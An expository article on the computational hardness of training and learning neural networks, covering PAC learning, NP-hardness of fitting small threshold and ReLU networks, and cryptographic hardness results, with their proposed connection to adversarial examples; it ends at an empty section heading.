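# Computational hardness of learning neural networks and what it explains about adversarial inputs

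## What does it mean that a network is hard to learn, and what is an adversarial input?

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed rule to it, such as "output 1 if the sum passes a threshold, otherwise 0". Training a network means searching for weights that make its output agree with labelled examples, such as photographs that people have marked "dog" or "not dog". Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have proved that, for some kinds of network, no efficient algorithm can carry out this search in every case, unless certain widely believed conjectures are false. Engineers have still trained networks with great success, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input can make an otherwise accurate network give the wrong answer. In 2018, a few theorists suggested that this weakness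 might be connected to the hardness theorems.

### Learning from examples

Learning to sort inputs into two classes can be hard for three reasons. A good classifier may not exist, as when the labels are coin flips. If one exists, it may take many examples to tell it apart from the bad ones. The number of examples needed is the sample complexity, which ignores computing time. Finally, finding the classifier may take an infeasible amount of computation, even with enough examples. This can happen even when a good classifier exists and few examples are needed to identify it, and that case matters most here.

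The standard way to make this precise is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the setup that Servedio (2025) describes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, inputs are strings of n bits or lists of n real numbers, drawn at random from an unknown distribution D. An unknown function f, from a known class of functions, labels each input. The algorithm receives m random labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis h. It PAC learns the class if, for every f in the class and every D, the error Pr[h(X) ≠ f(X)] is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, for any small α and δ the user picks. The δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, and the α allows for rare inputs missing from the sample.

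The textbook example is a conjunction, which is an AND of conditions on single bits, such as "x₁ and not x₃". The algorithm starts with the AND of all 2n possible conditions and removes every condition that some positive example violates. With n = 4 and the positive example 1100, it removes "not x₁", "not x₂", "x₃" and "x₄". It never removes a condition in f, since every positive example satisfies all of them, so the remaining conjunction agrees with f on all the examples.

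Agreement on the examples is enough because a hypothesis with high error is unlikely to agree with many of them. If its error is above α, it agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − α)^m, which is at most e^(−αm). There are 3^n conjunctions, so the probability that any with error above α agrees with all m examples is at most 3^n · e^(−αm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/α. For n = 100 bits and α = δ = 1%, that is about 11,400 examples, out of around 10^30 possible inputs.

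The same count works for any finite class, with the size of the class in place of 3^n. Servedio points out that polynomially many examples are enough even for the class of all Boolean circuits whose size is polynomial in n. But the count applies only if the algorithm has found a hypothesis that fits the examples. This is trivial for conjunctions, but the obvious method for circuits is to try them one after another, and there are exponentially many.

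### What "hard" means

In this literature, an algorithm is "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. The conjunction algorithm is efficient because it makes at most 2n checks per example, but an algorithm that tries all 2^n settings of n bits is not.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the dots of a graph so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that such problems have no efficient algorithms, and nobody has proved it. Hardness theorems about learning have to assume this conjecture or something stronger, because if P = NP,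 an efficient algorithm could find a circuit that fits the data.

A lot depends on what form of answer the algorithm may give. A proper learner must output a rule from the class it is learning, while an improper learner may output any rule that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Consider formulas that are an OR of three conjunctions. Learning them properly is hard, and the proof turns a graph with n dots into a training set:

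- Dot i becomes a positive example, a string of ones with a single zero in place i.
- A line between dots i and j becomes a negative example, with zeros in places i and j.

If a three-colouring exists, a formula that fits these examples exists too: for each colour, take the AND of the bits belonging to all dots *not* of that colour. The string for a red dot satisfies the red conjunction. The string for a line fails all three, because its two ends never share a colour. The converse also holds, so a fast proper learner would decide which graphs have three-colourings. (Learners may use random numbers, so the exact assumption is NP ≠ RP, meaning that some problems in NP have no efficient randomized algorithm of a certain kind.)

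Any OR of three conjunctions can be multiplied out into an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three conditions. There are at most about (2n)³ such clauses. With each clause treated as a new input bit, the conjunction algorithm learns the formula in polynomial time. Its answer is longer and has a different shape, but it predicts just as well. The NP-hardness came from requiring a particular form of answer, which isn't needed for good predictions. Some classes stay hard even for improper learners. Proofs of this representation-independent hardness rest on stronger assumptions, many of them from cryptography.

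Noise in the labels can also make an easy problem hard. Some function in the class fits all the labels in the realizable case, but there may be no such function in the agnostic case, where the algorithm has to come close to the best function in the class. A single threshold neuron computes a halfspace, the set of points on one side of a hyperplane. In the realizable case, each example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time. But if the best halfspace gets only 99% of the examples right, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a halfspace that gets even 51% right, unless P = NP, according to results that Servedio surveys.

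NP-hardness is a worst-case notion, which means it rules out an efficient algorithm that solves every instance, but most instances may still be easy. Average-case hardness is stronger. It means that every efficient algorithm fails on random instances drawn from a specified distribution. Factoring illustrates the difference. Half of all whole numbers are even, so 2 is an obvious factor, but cryptographers rely on the belief that the product of two large random primes is hard to factor.

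All of these notions concern whole classes of problems as their size n grows. Any single function f has a fast and perfect learner, the program that ignores the examples and prints f. And if n is bounded, exhaustive search takes a constant number of steps, though the constant may be enormous. So under a typical hardness theorem, every efficient algorithm fails, as n grows, on some functions in the class and some distributions of inputs. This implies nothing about one trained network with a fixed number of weights, which may be an easy member of a hard class. A network may also be impractical to train even though its class counts as easy, since a running time of n^50 is polynomial.

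### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that changes too small for a person to notice could do this to image-recognition networks, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Security researchers had met the problem in spam filtering about a decade earlier. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts how Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, fooled linear filters by making a few careful changes to emails while keeping them readable.

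The usual measure of the weakness is robust error. Let ε be the perturbation size, the largest change the adversary may make, measured in some norm ‖·‖ or, for bit strings, in flipped bits. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, write the robust error of h as

Pr over X from D [ there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε such that h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z) ].

This probability is the ordinary error when ε = 0. A positive ε makes the standard much stricter, because a single misclassified point anywhere within distance ε of X counts as an error. A robust classifier keeps this probability small.

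The formula compares the classifier's answer with the true label at the perturbed point X + z. Many papers instead compare it with the label of the original point, so the adversary wins if h(X + z) ≠ f(X). *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the version with f(X + z) "exact in the ball", because h must match f everywhere near X, and the version with f(X) "constant in the ball", because h must keep one label there. The two versions agree if no perturbation of size ε changes the true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls this condition "truth proximity", and it is a reasonable assumption when the changes to a photograph are invisible.

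Without that condition, the two versions can disagree completely. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of a parity function, which reports whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true function has a constant-in-the-ball error of 1 and an exact-in-the-ball error of 0. The problem gets worse as the adversary's budget grows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that a constant function minimises the constant-in-the-ball error when the adversary may change the whole input.

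The exact version has problems too. Computing it requires true labels at perturbed points, which are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out in choosing the other definition. It can also require information that the data do not contain. Suppose the first two bits of every input are always equal, and f outputs one of them. No sample, however large, reveals which bit, and for ordinary error it makes no difference. But if an adversary flips one of the two bits, the two candidates for f disagree on the resulting input, and Gourdeau and colleagues show that every hypothesis then has robust error of at least 1/2 against one of the candidates. Bubeck and colleagues introduce the problem with the exact version but state their formal definitions with the constant one. The difference matters little when the classes lie far apart, but for theorems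 about bit strings one has to check which version they use.

In a linear classifier, small changes to many numbers in the input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose the classifier takes 10,000 numbers, gives each a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and answers "yes" when the weighted sum, its score, is above zero. An adversary may shift each number up or down by 0.01. To raise the score as much as possible, the adversary shifts numbers with positive weights up and those with negative weights down. To lower it, the adversary does the reverse. Each shift then moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 in the same direction, for a total of 1. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. For an input with a score of 0.5, the adversary can move the score twice as far as needed to change the answer, while a random shift would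 have to land 50 standard deviations from the mean.

In general, with n inputs and weights of equal size, the chosen shift has √n times the effect of the random one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues had already found the gap between chosen and random changes in neural networks. On handwritten digits, chosen distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but reduced accuracy only to 51%.

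Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly near a typical input. That claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that the networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. So the linear classifier is best taken as an illustration of what high dimension makes possible, and the cause of the vulnerability in real networks is still disputed.

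The linear classifier is also easy to learn, so its weakness does not come from computational hardness. Hardness becomes relevant when we look for a more robust classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a network with at least one hidden layer and enough neurons can represent functions that resist small perturbations, but that this doesn't guarantee a training algorithm will find one. Like an ordinary classifier, a robust one can exist but be computationally hard to find. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) therefore ask whether a robust classifier exists, whether a computer can evaluate it quickly, how many examples are needed to learn it, and whether it can be learned efficiently. Bubeck and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that adversarial inputs might persist because robust classifiers are computationally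 hard to learn, rather than because none exist, there is too little data, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

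## Why is it NP-hard to fit even a three-neuron network to data?

The oldest hardness theorems about neural networks concern reproducing the labels of a given list of examples, which is a more modest task than prediction. Stephen Judd called this the loading problem. Given an architecture (the neurons, the connections between them and the rule each neuron applies) and a list of labelled examples, the problem is to decide whether any weights make the network's output correct on every example. Linear programming solves it for a single threshold neuron, but it is NP-hard for three neurons.

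### Judd's theorem

Judd proved in 1987 that loading is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning* (Judd, 1988), published as a book in 1990, added many special cases. Honavar (*Book Review*, 1992) reports that the proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a formula so that every clause, an OR of three conditions, is true. Loading stays NP-complete if the network has depth two and no neuron takes more than three inputs, if the network has to get only 67% of the examples right, or if there are just three examples.

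Loading can be hard with only three examples in Judd's theorem because the network is part of the problem's input. Its wiring can be as large and irregular as the 3SAT formula requires, so the difficulty can come from the wiring. Some restrictions on the wiring remove this difficulty. For shallow networks, Judd drew a graph of how the groups of neurons behind different outputs overlap. If this graph is close enough to a tree, loading takes polynomial time, but if it is a flat grid, loading is NP-complete. Síma (1994), in *Loading Deep Networks Is Hard*, later proved NP-completeness for a regular, triangular family of deep networks that Judd had left open.

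An engineer could still object that nobody would build Judd's hard networks. His theorem doesn't identify any single network that is hard for every algorithm, and the number of hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the output) in his networks grows with the number of inputs.

### From splitting a set to separating points

In 1988, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (journal version 1992) that training is hard even for about the simplest multilayer network. The network has n binary inputs, two hidden threshold neurons that each receive all the inputs, and one threshold neuron that combines the two hidden outputs. Only n varies. Deciding whether such a network can fit a list of examples is NP-complete, even when the number of examples is only proportional to n.

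Each of the two hidden neurons defines a halfspace. Suppose for now that the output neuron computes an AND. The network then classifies an input as positive exactly when it lies in both halfspaces, so fitting the data means finding two halfspaces whose intersection contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Blum and Rivest show that this is at least as hard as set splitting, which László Lovász had proved NP-complete. An instance of set splitting consists of n elements and a list of subsets. The task is to divide the elements into two groups so that no listed subset lies wholly inside one group, as when a teacher divides a class between two rooms and wants no clique to end up all together. The reduction turns the instance into labelled points with n coordinates:

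- The origin, all zeros, is positive.
- For each element i, the unit vector with a single 1 in place i is negative.
- For each listed subset, the vector with ones in the places of its elements is positive.

For the elements 1, 2, 3 and the subsets {1,2} and {2,3}, one valid split is {1,3} and {2}. This split gives the halfspaces −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ + ½ > 0 and 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + ½ > 0. A point counts as positive if it lies in both.

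| Point | Label | −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ + ½ | 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | positive | ½ | ½ |
| 110 (subset {1,2}) | positive | 2½ | 2½ |
| 011 (subset {2,3}) | positive | 2½ | 2½ |
| 100 | negative | −½ | 3½ |
| 010 | negative | 3½ | −½ |
| 001 | negative | −½ | 3½ |

The same construction works for any valid split. Each group's halfspace gives weight −1 to the elements in the group and weight n to all the others, then adds ½. The unit vector of a group member scores −½, so it lies outside the halfspace. A listed subset has at least one element outside the group, which contributes n, and at most n − 1 elements in the group, which contribute −1 each. Its score is therefore at least n − (n − 1) + ½ = 1½, so it lies inside the halfspace.

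For the reverse direction, suppose two halfspaces fit the points. The first has the form w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0. The origin is positive, so b > 0. Every unit vector is negative, so it falls outside at least one of the halfspaces. Element i goes in the first group if its unit vector falls outside the first halfspace, and in the second group otherwise. Each i in the first group has wᵢ + b ≤ 0, so wᵢ ≤ −b. If a listed subset with k elements lay inside this group, its vector would score at most −kb + b, which is zero or less. But that vector is a positive example, so it must score above zero. So no listed subset lies inside the first group, and the same argument covers the second.

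Adding the subset {1,3} also adds the positive point 101. Two of the three elements must share one of the two groups, and every pair is now a listed subset, so no split exists. By the reverse direction, no two halfspaces fit the seven points. There is also a direct proof. Two of the three unit vectors must fall outside the same halfspace, say 100 and 001. Then w₁ + b ≤ 0 and w₃ + b ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₃ + b ≤ −b < 0, and 101 falls outside too.

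A fast algorithm for fitting the points would therefore decide every instance of set splitting. Nimrod Megiddo had shown in 1986 that separating points with two hyperplanes is NP-complete, but his proof requires arbitrary coordinates and does not apply when the coordinates are binary.

### Allowing any output neuron

If the output neuron may be an OR instead of an AND, the seven points are easy to fit. One hidden neuron fires when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ < ½ and the other when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1½. The unit vectors, whose coordinates sum to 1, are the only ones of the seven where neither fires. The same construction fits every instance whose subsets all have at least two elements, so the reduction as it stands does not prove hardness for networks whose output neuron is not fixed in advance.

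Blum and Rivest fix this by adding three inputs and six points. The original points are zero on the new inputs, and the added points are zero on the old ones. On the new inputs, the added points are 101 and 011, which are labeled positive, and 100, 010, 001 and 111, which are labeled negative.

This excludes an OR output, which would require all the negative points to lie in an intersection of two halfspaces and all the positive points to lie outside it. Each of the positive points 000, 101 and 011 would have to lie outside at least one of the two halfspaces, so one halfspace would have to exclude two of them while containing all four negative points. But any two of these positive points have the same midpoint as some pair of negative points. For example, (½, 0, ½) is the midpoint of both 000 and 101, and of 100 and 001. The shared midpoint would have to lie both inside and outside the halfspace,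 which is impossible. The same argument excludes an output neuron that relies on just one of the hidden neurons. The output neuron cannot compute an XOR either, which fires when exactly one hidden neuron does, because no threshold neuron can compute that function.

The only remaining possibility is an AND, perhaps with a hidden neuron's output reversed, which the earlier proof covers. When a split exists, a three-neuron network can still fit the data with the extra points included. In the example, adding x₄ + x₅ − x₆ to the first score and subtracting it from the second leaves the scores of the original six points unchanged and puts all six new points on the correct side. With the subsets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, the construction gives 13 points with six coordinates each that no three-neuron threshold network can fit.

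### Sigmoid and piecewise-linear neurons

Engineers in the 1980s trained networks by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The method needs neurons whose output changes gradually, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. Blum and Rivest conjectured that their theorem extends to sigmoid neurons.

In *On a Learnability Question Associated to Neural Networks with Continuous Activations* (1994), DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag proved a first result of this kind. They showed that loading is again NP-complete for binary inputs and two hidden neurons that output 0 for sums below 0, the sum itself between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. They also pointed out that the answer to Blum and Rivest's question depends on which sigmoid-shaped function the network uses. Some smooth, bounded, very artificial functions allow a network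 to fit any data, which makes loading trivial. For the standard sigmoid, they conjectured NP-completeness but did not prove it. Judd's results do cover the standard sigmoid, but according to DasGupta and colleagues, his examples fix so much of what happens inside the network that the choice of function makes almost no difference.

Blum and Rivest also observed that fitting a network to data takes polynomial time if the numbers of inputs and hidden neurons are both fixed. A threshold neuron divides the data points with a hyperplane, and a hyperplane can divide m points in d dimensions in only about m^d ways, so an algorithm can try every pair of divisions for the two hidden neurons. For 1,000 points in the plane, there are around 10¹² pairs, which is feasible. With 100 inputs, there are around 10⁶⁰⁰. The hardness in Blum and Rivest's theorem thus depends on having many inputs.

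### ReLU neurons and low dimension

Most later work concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018), Boob, Dey and Lan proved a close counterpart of Blum and Rivest's theorem for a small ReLU network. If the output is a plain weighted sum of the hidden neurons, an exact fit with one ReLU is a linear programming problem and an exact fit with two is NP-hard, as Goel and colleagues showed in 2021. When no exact fit exists, even finding the best single ReLU is NP-hard.

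All these proofs need the number of inputs to grow. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that two inputs are enough if the number of hidden neurons can grow instead. They build their proof from ridges of height 1 that run straight across the plane, each made from four ReLUs. A cluster of data points can force exactly one ridge to pass through a given place, in one of a few directions. The direction encodes a choice in a logic puzzle, a variant of 3SAT in which every clause must contain exactly one true variable. Each variable gets a ridge with two possible directions, for true and false, and each clause gets a ridge with three, one for each variable that could be the true one.

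Further data points, all with label 1, make these choices consistent. Each lies where one of a clause's possible ridges would cross the "false" ridge of the corresponding variable. Ridge heights add, so exactly one of the two ridges must pass through the point. The variable must therefore be true if it is the one chosen for the clause, and false otherwise. For m clauses and n variables, a fit with 4(m + n) ReLUs exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The same idea works for threshold neurons, with two neurons per ridge instead of four.

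This doesn't contradict the polynomial-time results, which fix both the number of ReLUs, k, and the input dimension, d. An algorithm published by Arora and colleagues in 2018 finds the best fit to n points in roughly 2^k · n^(dk) steps. Froese and Hertrich proved that the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d, even for an exact fit with four ReLUs, under the exponential time hypothesis (the conjecture that 3SAT needs exponential time). They had proved a similar bound for finding the best fit with a single ReLU in an earlier paper with Rolf Niedermeier, *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021).

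Finding an approximate fit is also NP-hard if "approximate" means within some factor of the smallest possible error. Froese and Hertrich's reductions concern whether the error can be zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so an algorithm with such a guarantee would find an exact fit whenever one exists. Goel and colleagues proved some hardness results for the case where the error may exceed the optimum by a fixed amount, but Froese and Hertrich left open how the hardness of this case depends on the number of inputs and neurons.

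It is still not fully known which networks are easy to train and which are hard. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for training ReLU networks of any fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron, and describe the case of arbitrary fixed-size networks as a prominent open question. They also show how to convert any fixed-size architecture into one of the same depth that is at least as expressive and that their algorithm can train. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that choosing the smallest architecture is also hard for every fixed input dimension, including dimension one, although its reduction builds a target function for the network to match rather than a list of examples.

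### Harder than NP

NP-hardness is a lower limit on difficulty, and exact training can be harder. For threshold neurons, the loading problem belongs to NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. With real-valued outputs, it may not be able to, because the right weights may not have a short description.

The relevant class is ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, which contains the problems that reduce efficiently to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) that training is among the hardest problems in this class, but they used specially designed wiring and neurons that output their weighted sum unchanged. Zhang had sketched a similar result in 1992. Bertschinger,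 Hertrich and colleagues removed the special wiring in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022). Their networks have two inputs, one layer of ReLUs and two outputs, with every possible connection between consecutive layers, and the data have only 13 distinct labels.

In the proof by Bertschinger and colleagues, a group of data points determines the network's function near a strip of the plane except for one slope, which represents a real number. A data point where several strips cross can enforce X + Y = Z. The second output makes it possible to enforce X · Y = 1, because both outputs depend on the same hidden neurons. Together, these two kinds of equation can require irrational numbers. For example, if Y + Y = X and X · Y = 1, the only positive solution for X is √2. So a network can fit some training sets of whole numbers exactly, but only with irrational weights.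 With one output, the problem is in NP. For sigmoid neurons, Bertschinger and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether any algorithm can decide if a fit exists.

This result has limited practical meaning because real computers store weights with finitely many digits. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) studied training when the weights are fractions whose length in bits is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Training ReLU networks of any depth is then NP-complete, so it is still NP-hard but without the extra difficulty. Training deep networks whose neurons compute a polynomial such as x² is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so over many layers the numbers become too long to write out. The proof for polynomial networks needs an unusual measure of error, but Doron-Arad and Mossel also prove a slightly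 weaker version with a standard one.

### What follows for learning

If the loading problem is hard, so is proper PAC learning. Suppose an efficient algorithm could properly learn three-neuron threshold networks. We could then load a list of m examples by giving the algorithm random draws from the list and requiring an error of at most 1/(2m), with a failure probability of at most ½. A network that gets even one example wrong has an error of at least 1/m, so whenever the learner succeeds, its network fits the whole list. If a fit exists, this procedure finds one at least half the time. If none exists, checking the output against the list always shows that it doesn't fit, and a time limit stops any learner that would run forever. Because loading is NP-complete, such a procedure would imply RP = NP. DasGupta and colleagues draw the same conclusion for their piecewise-linear neurons.

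The argument depends on a peculiar distribution in which the only inputs are a short list of points that encode a puzzle. On less contrived data, a network can predict well while getting some of its training examples wrong. Judd therefore went too far in arguing that intractable loading makes generalisation intractable too, on the grounds that a network that cannot memorise its examples cannot generalise from them. Honavar made a related objection in 1992, that Judd's measure of difficulty does not account for regularities in the data, such as similar inputs having similar labels. The theorems leave open whether data with such regularities are easy to fit.

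These hardness results also fix the architecture in advance, and a bigger network can make the same points easy to fit. With binary inputs, a halfspace can separate any single point from all the others. A network with an AND output and one hidden neuron for each negative example can therefore fit any list of examples in which no point has both labels, and its weights can be written down without a search. Blum and Rivest's construction has n + 4 negative examples, so n + 4 hidden neurons are enough, although the problem is NP-hard with two. For ReLU networks, one hidden neuron per data point is always enough.

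However, enlarging the network doesn't make loading easy in general. Blum and Rivest state that loading stays NP-complete for AND-output networks with k hidden neurons, where k may grow like any fixed power of n, such as n². The hard lists for such a network must contain more than k negative examples. The problem becomes easy when the network is large relative to its data.

Changing the form of the answer can also help, as it did for an OR of three conjunctions. Blum and Rivest proved that loading remains NP-complete for a network with an XOR output, if inputs may take three values. The XOR is positive when the two hidden scores have opposite signs, meaning their product is negative. This product expands into a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single threshold neuron can therefore fit the same data if it also receives these pairwise products as inputs. An improper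 learner can find that neuron's weights by linear programming, which avoids the NP-hardness.

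## Are there networks that no efficient algorithm can learn, whatever form its answer takes?

If standard cryptography is secure, some networks are hard to learn even when the learner may answer with any program. A learner has to predict a function's new values from earlier ones, and cryptographers design functions for which an outsider cannot do this.

### Four tools from cryptography

A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. An efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but given f(x) for a random n-bit x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to that value. A chance is negligible if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/n^c once n is large enough. The usual candidate is the multiplication of two large random primes, since factoring the product seems to be hard.

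A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to build such a generator from any one-way function.

A pseudorandom function family contains one function for each n-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from one whose values were each chosen by a coin toss, even if the algorithm can query the function at inputs of its choice. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built such families from pseudorandom generators in 1986.

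In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes a key that lets anyone encrypt messages and keeps a secret key for decrypting them. This requires a trapdoor function, a one-way function that is easy to invert for anyone who knows a certain secret. As far as anyone knows, one-way functions could exist without trapdoor functions.

### How a learner would break a pseudorandom function

Valiant already noted in 1984 that pseudorandom functions are hard to learn. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn them with an error of 10%. A tester who is given an unknown function could then find out whether it is pseudorandom or truly random:

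- Evaluate the function at polynomially many random inputs and give the results to the learner as labelled examples.
- Compare the learner's hypothesis with the function on 1,000 fresh random inputs.

If the function is pseudorandom, the hypothesis should be right about 900 times. If it is truly random, its values at fresh inputs are coin tosses independent of the training examples, so the hypothesis should be right about 500 times. (A fresh input could repeat a training input, but with 2^n possible inputs this almost never happens.) The procedure therefore distinguishes the two cases efficiently, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

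The tester only runs the hypothesis, without examining its form, so the argument covers improper learners. It also rules out learners that do barely better than guessing, because the tester could detect an accuracy of ½ + 1/n^c using a polynomial number of fresh inputs. As Servedio explains, the result holds even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner can also request labels for inputs it chooses.

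The difficulty is computational and doesn't come from a shortage of data. There are 2^n keys, so the counting argument for conjunctions applies with 2^n in place of 3^n. For n = 100 and α = δ = 1%, about 7,400 examples are enough for any key that fits them to predict well. But trying the keys one by one could take 2^100 attempts, or about 10^30.

Every function in the family has a circuit of polynomial size, and threshold neurons can replace the circuit's gates. For example, a neuron that fires when x + y ≥ 1½ computes an AND. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all threshold networks of polynomial size.

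These networks may have many layers, but the examples show only the final output. Including the intermediate values can make efficient learning possible. In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) study a single threshold neuron that runs repeatedly, each time reading its own earlier outputs. They prove that such a neuron can simulate any threshold network of size s in about s² steps. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn these neurons from their final answers alone. But if the training data include every intermediate output, linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time.

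### Kearns and Valiant's theorem

The argument from pseudorandom functions left open whether simpler classes are also hard to learn. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1989; journal version 1994) proved that Boolean formulas, finite automata and threshold networks with a constant number of layers are.

Suppose Bob sends encrypted messages to Alice, and Eve intercepts them. Eve has Alice's public key, so she can encrypt messages of her own. Each resulting ciphertext, paired with its original message, is a labelled example of Alice's decryption function. If Eve could learn this function from examples, she could read Bob's messages. So if the encryption is secure, the decryption function is hard to learn.

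Kearns and Valiant stress that this is a fair learning problem, because the secret key gives Alice a small circuit for decryption. A one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob share a long table of random bits and use each bit once, is also unpredictable. But no small circuit describes the table, so if a learner failed to predict it, that would not be evidence of computational hardness.

In the RSA cryptosystem, Alice picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product N together with an exponent e. Bob encrypts a message x as x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. Alice decrypts a ciphertext y by computing y^d mod N, where the secret exponent d satisfies d · e = 1 mod (p − 1)(q − 1). She can find d easily because she knows p and q.

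A classifier outputs a single bit, so Kearns and Valiant ask the learner only for the last bit of the message, which shows whether the message is odd or even. Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr had proved that any efficient method for predicting this bit with probability ½ + 1/n^c can be turned into an efficient method for decrypting RSA.

We still have to show that a shallow network can decrypt. The usual way to compute y^d mod N is to square y repeatedly and multiply together the powers whose exponents add up to d. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before, so a network that works this way needs more layers as the numbers get longer. Kearns and Valiant avoid this by including the repeated squares in the input, so each example lists y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all mod N. This doesn't make Eve's task any easier, since she could have computed the squares herself from y and N. The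 decrypting network now only has to multiply the right powers together mod N.

A toy case has N = 33 = 3 × 11, public exponent 3 and secret exponent 7. The exponents match because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2 × 10 = 20. The message 2 encrypts to 2³ = 8. Squaring 8 gives 64, or 31 mod 33, and squaring 31 gives 961, or 4 mod 33. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, decryption means multiplying the first three entries of the list: 8 × 31 × 4 = 992, which is 2 mod 33. Other messages work the same way:

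| Message | Ciphertext y | y, y², y⁴ mod 33 | Product mod 33 | Label (last bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8, 31, 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | 31, 4, 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | 26, 16, 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 13 | 13, 4, 16 | 7 | 1 |

Numbers this small only show the mechanism and offer no security. Eve could easily factor 33, or encrypt all 33 possible messages and see which one matches the ciphertext. She can do neither when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

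Kearns and Valiant's full list for N = 33 has four more entries, which aren't needed for the exponent 7. In general, the decrypting network has to multiply a fixed subset of the listed numbers, take the remainder mod N and output its last bit.

A constant number of threshold layers is enough to multiply a long list of numbers. Threshold neurons can count, so a few layers can add a long list of numbers, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Modulo a small prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so a network can look up the exponents, add them and look up the result. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so their product is 2⁵ = 32, which is 2 mod 5. The remainders modulo enough small primes determine the whole product.

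If an efficient algorithm could learn constant-depth threshold networks, Eve could run it on lists she had made herself, apply its hypothesis to the list for Bob's ciphertext, and use the theorem of Alexi and colleagues to recover his message. Kearns and Valiant also prove versions of their theorem by assuming instead that it is hard to factor products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, or that it is hard to recognise which numbers are squares mod N.

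### Uniform inputs and two layers

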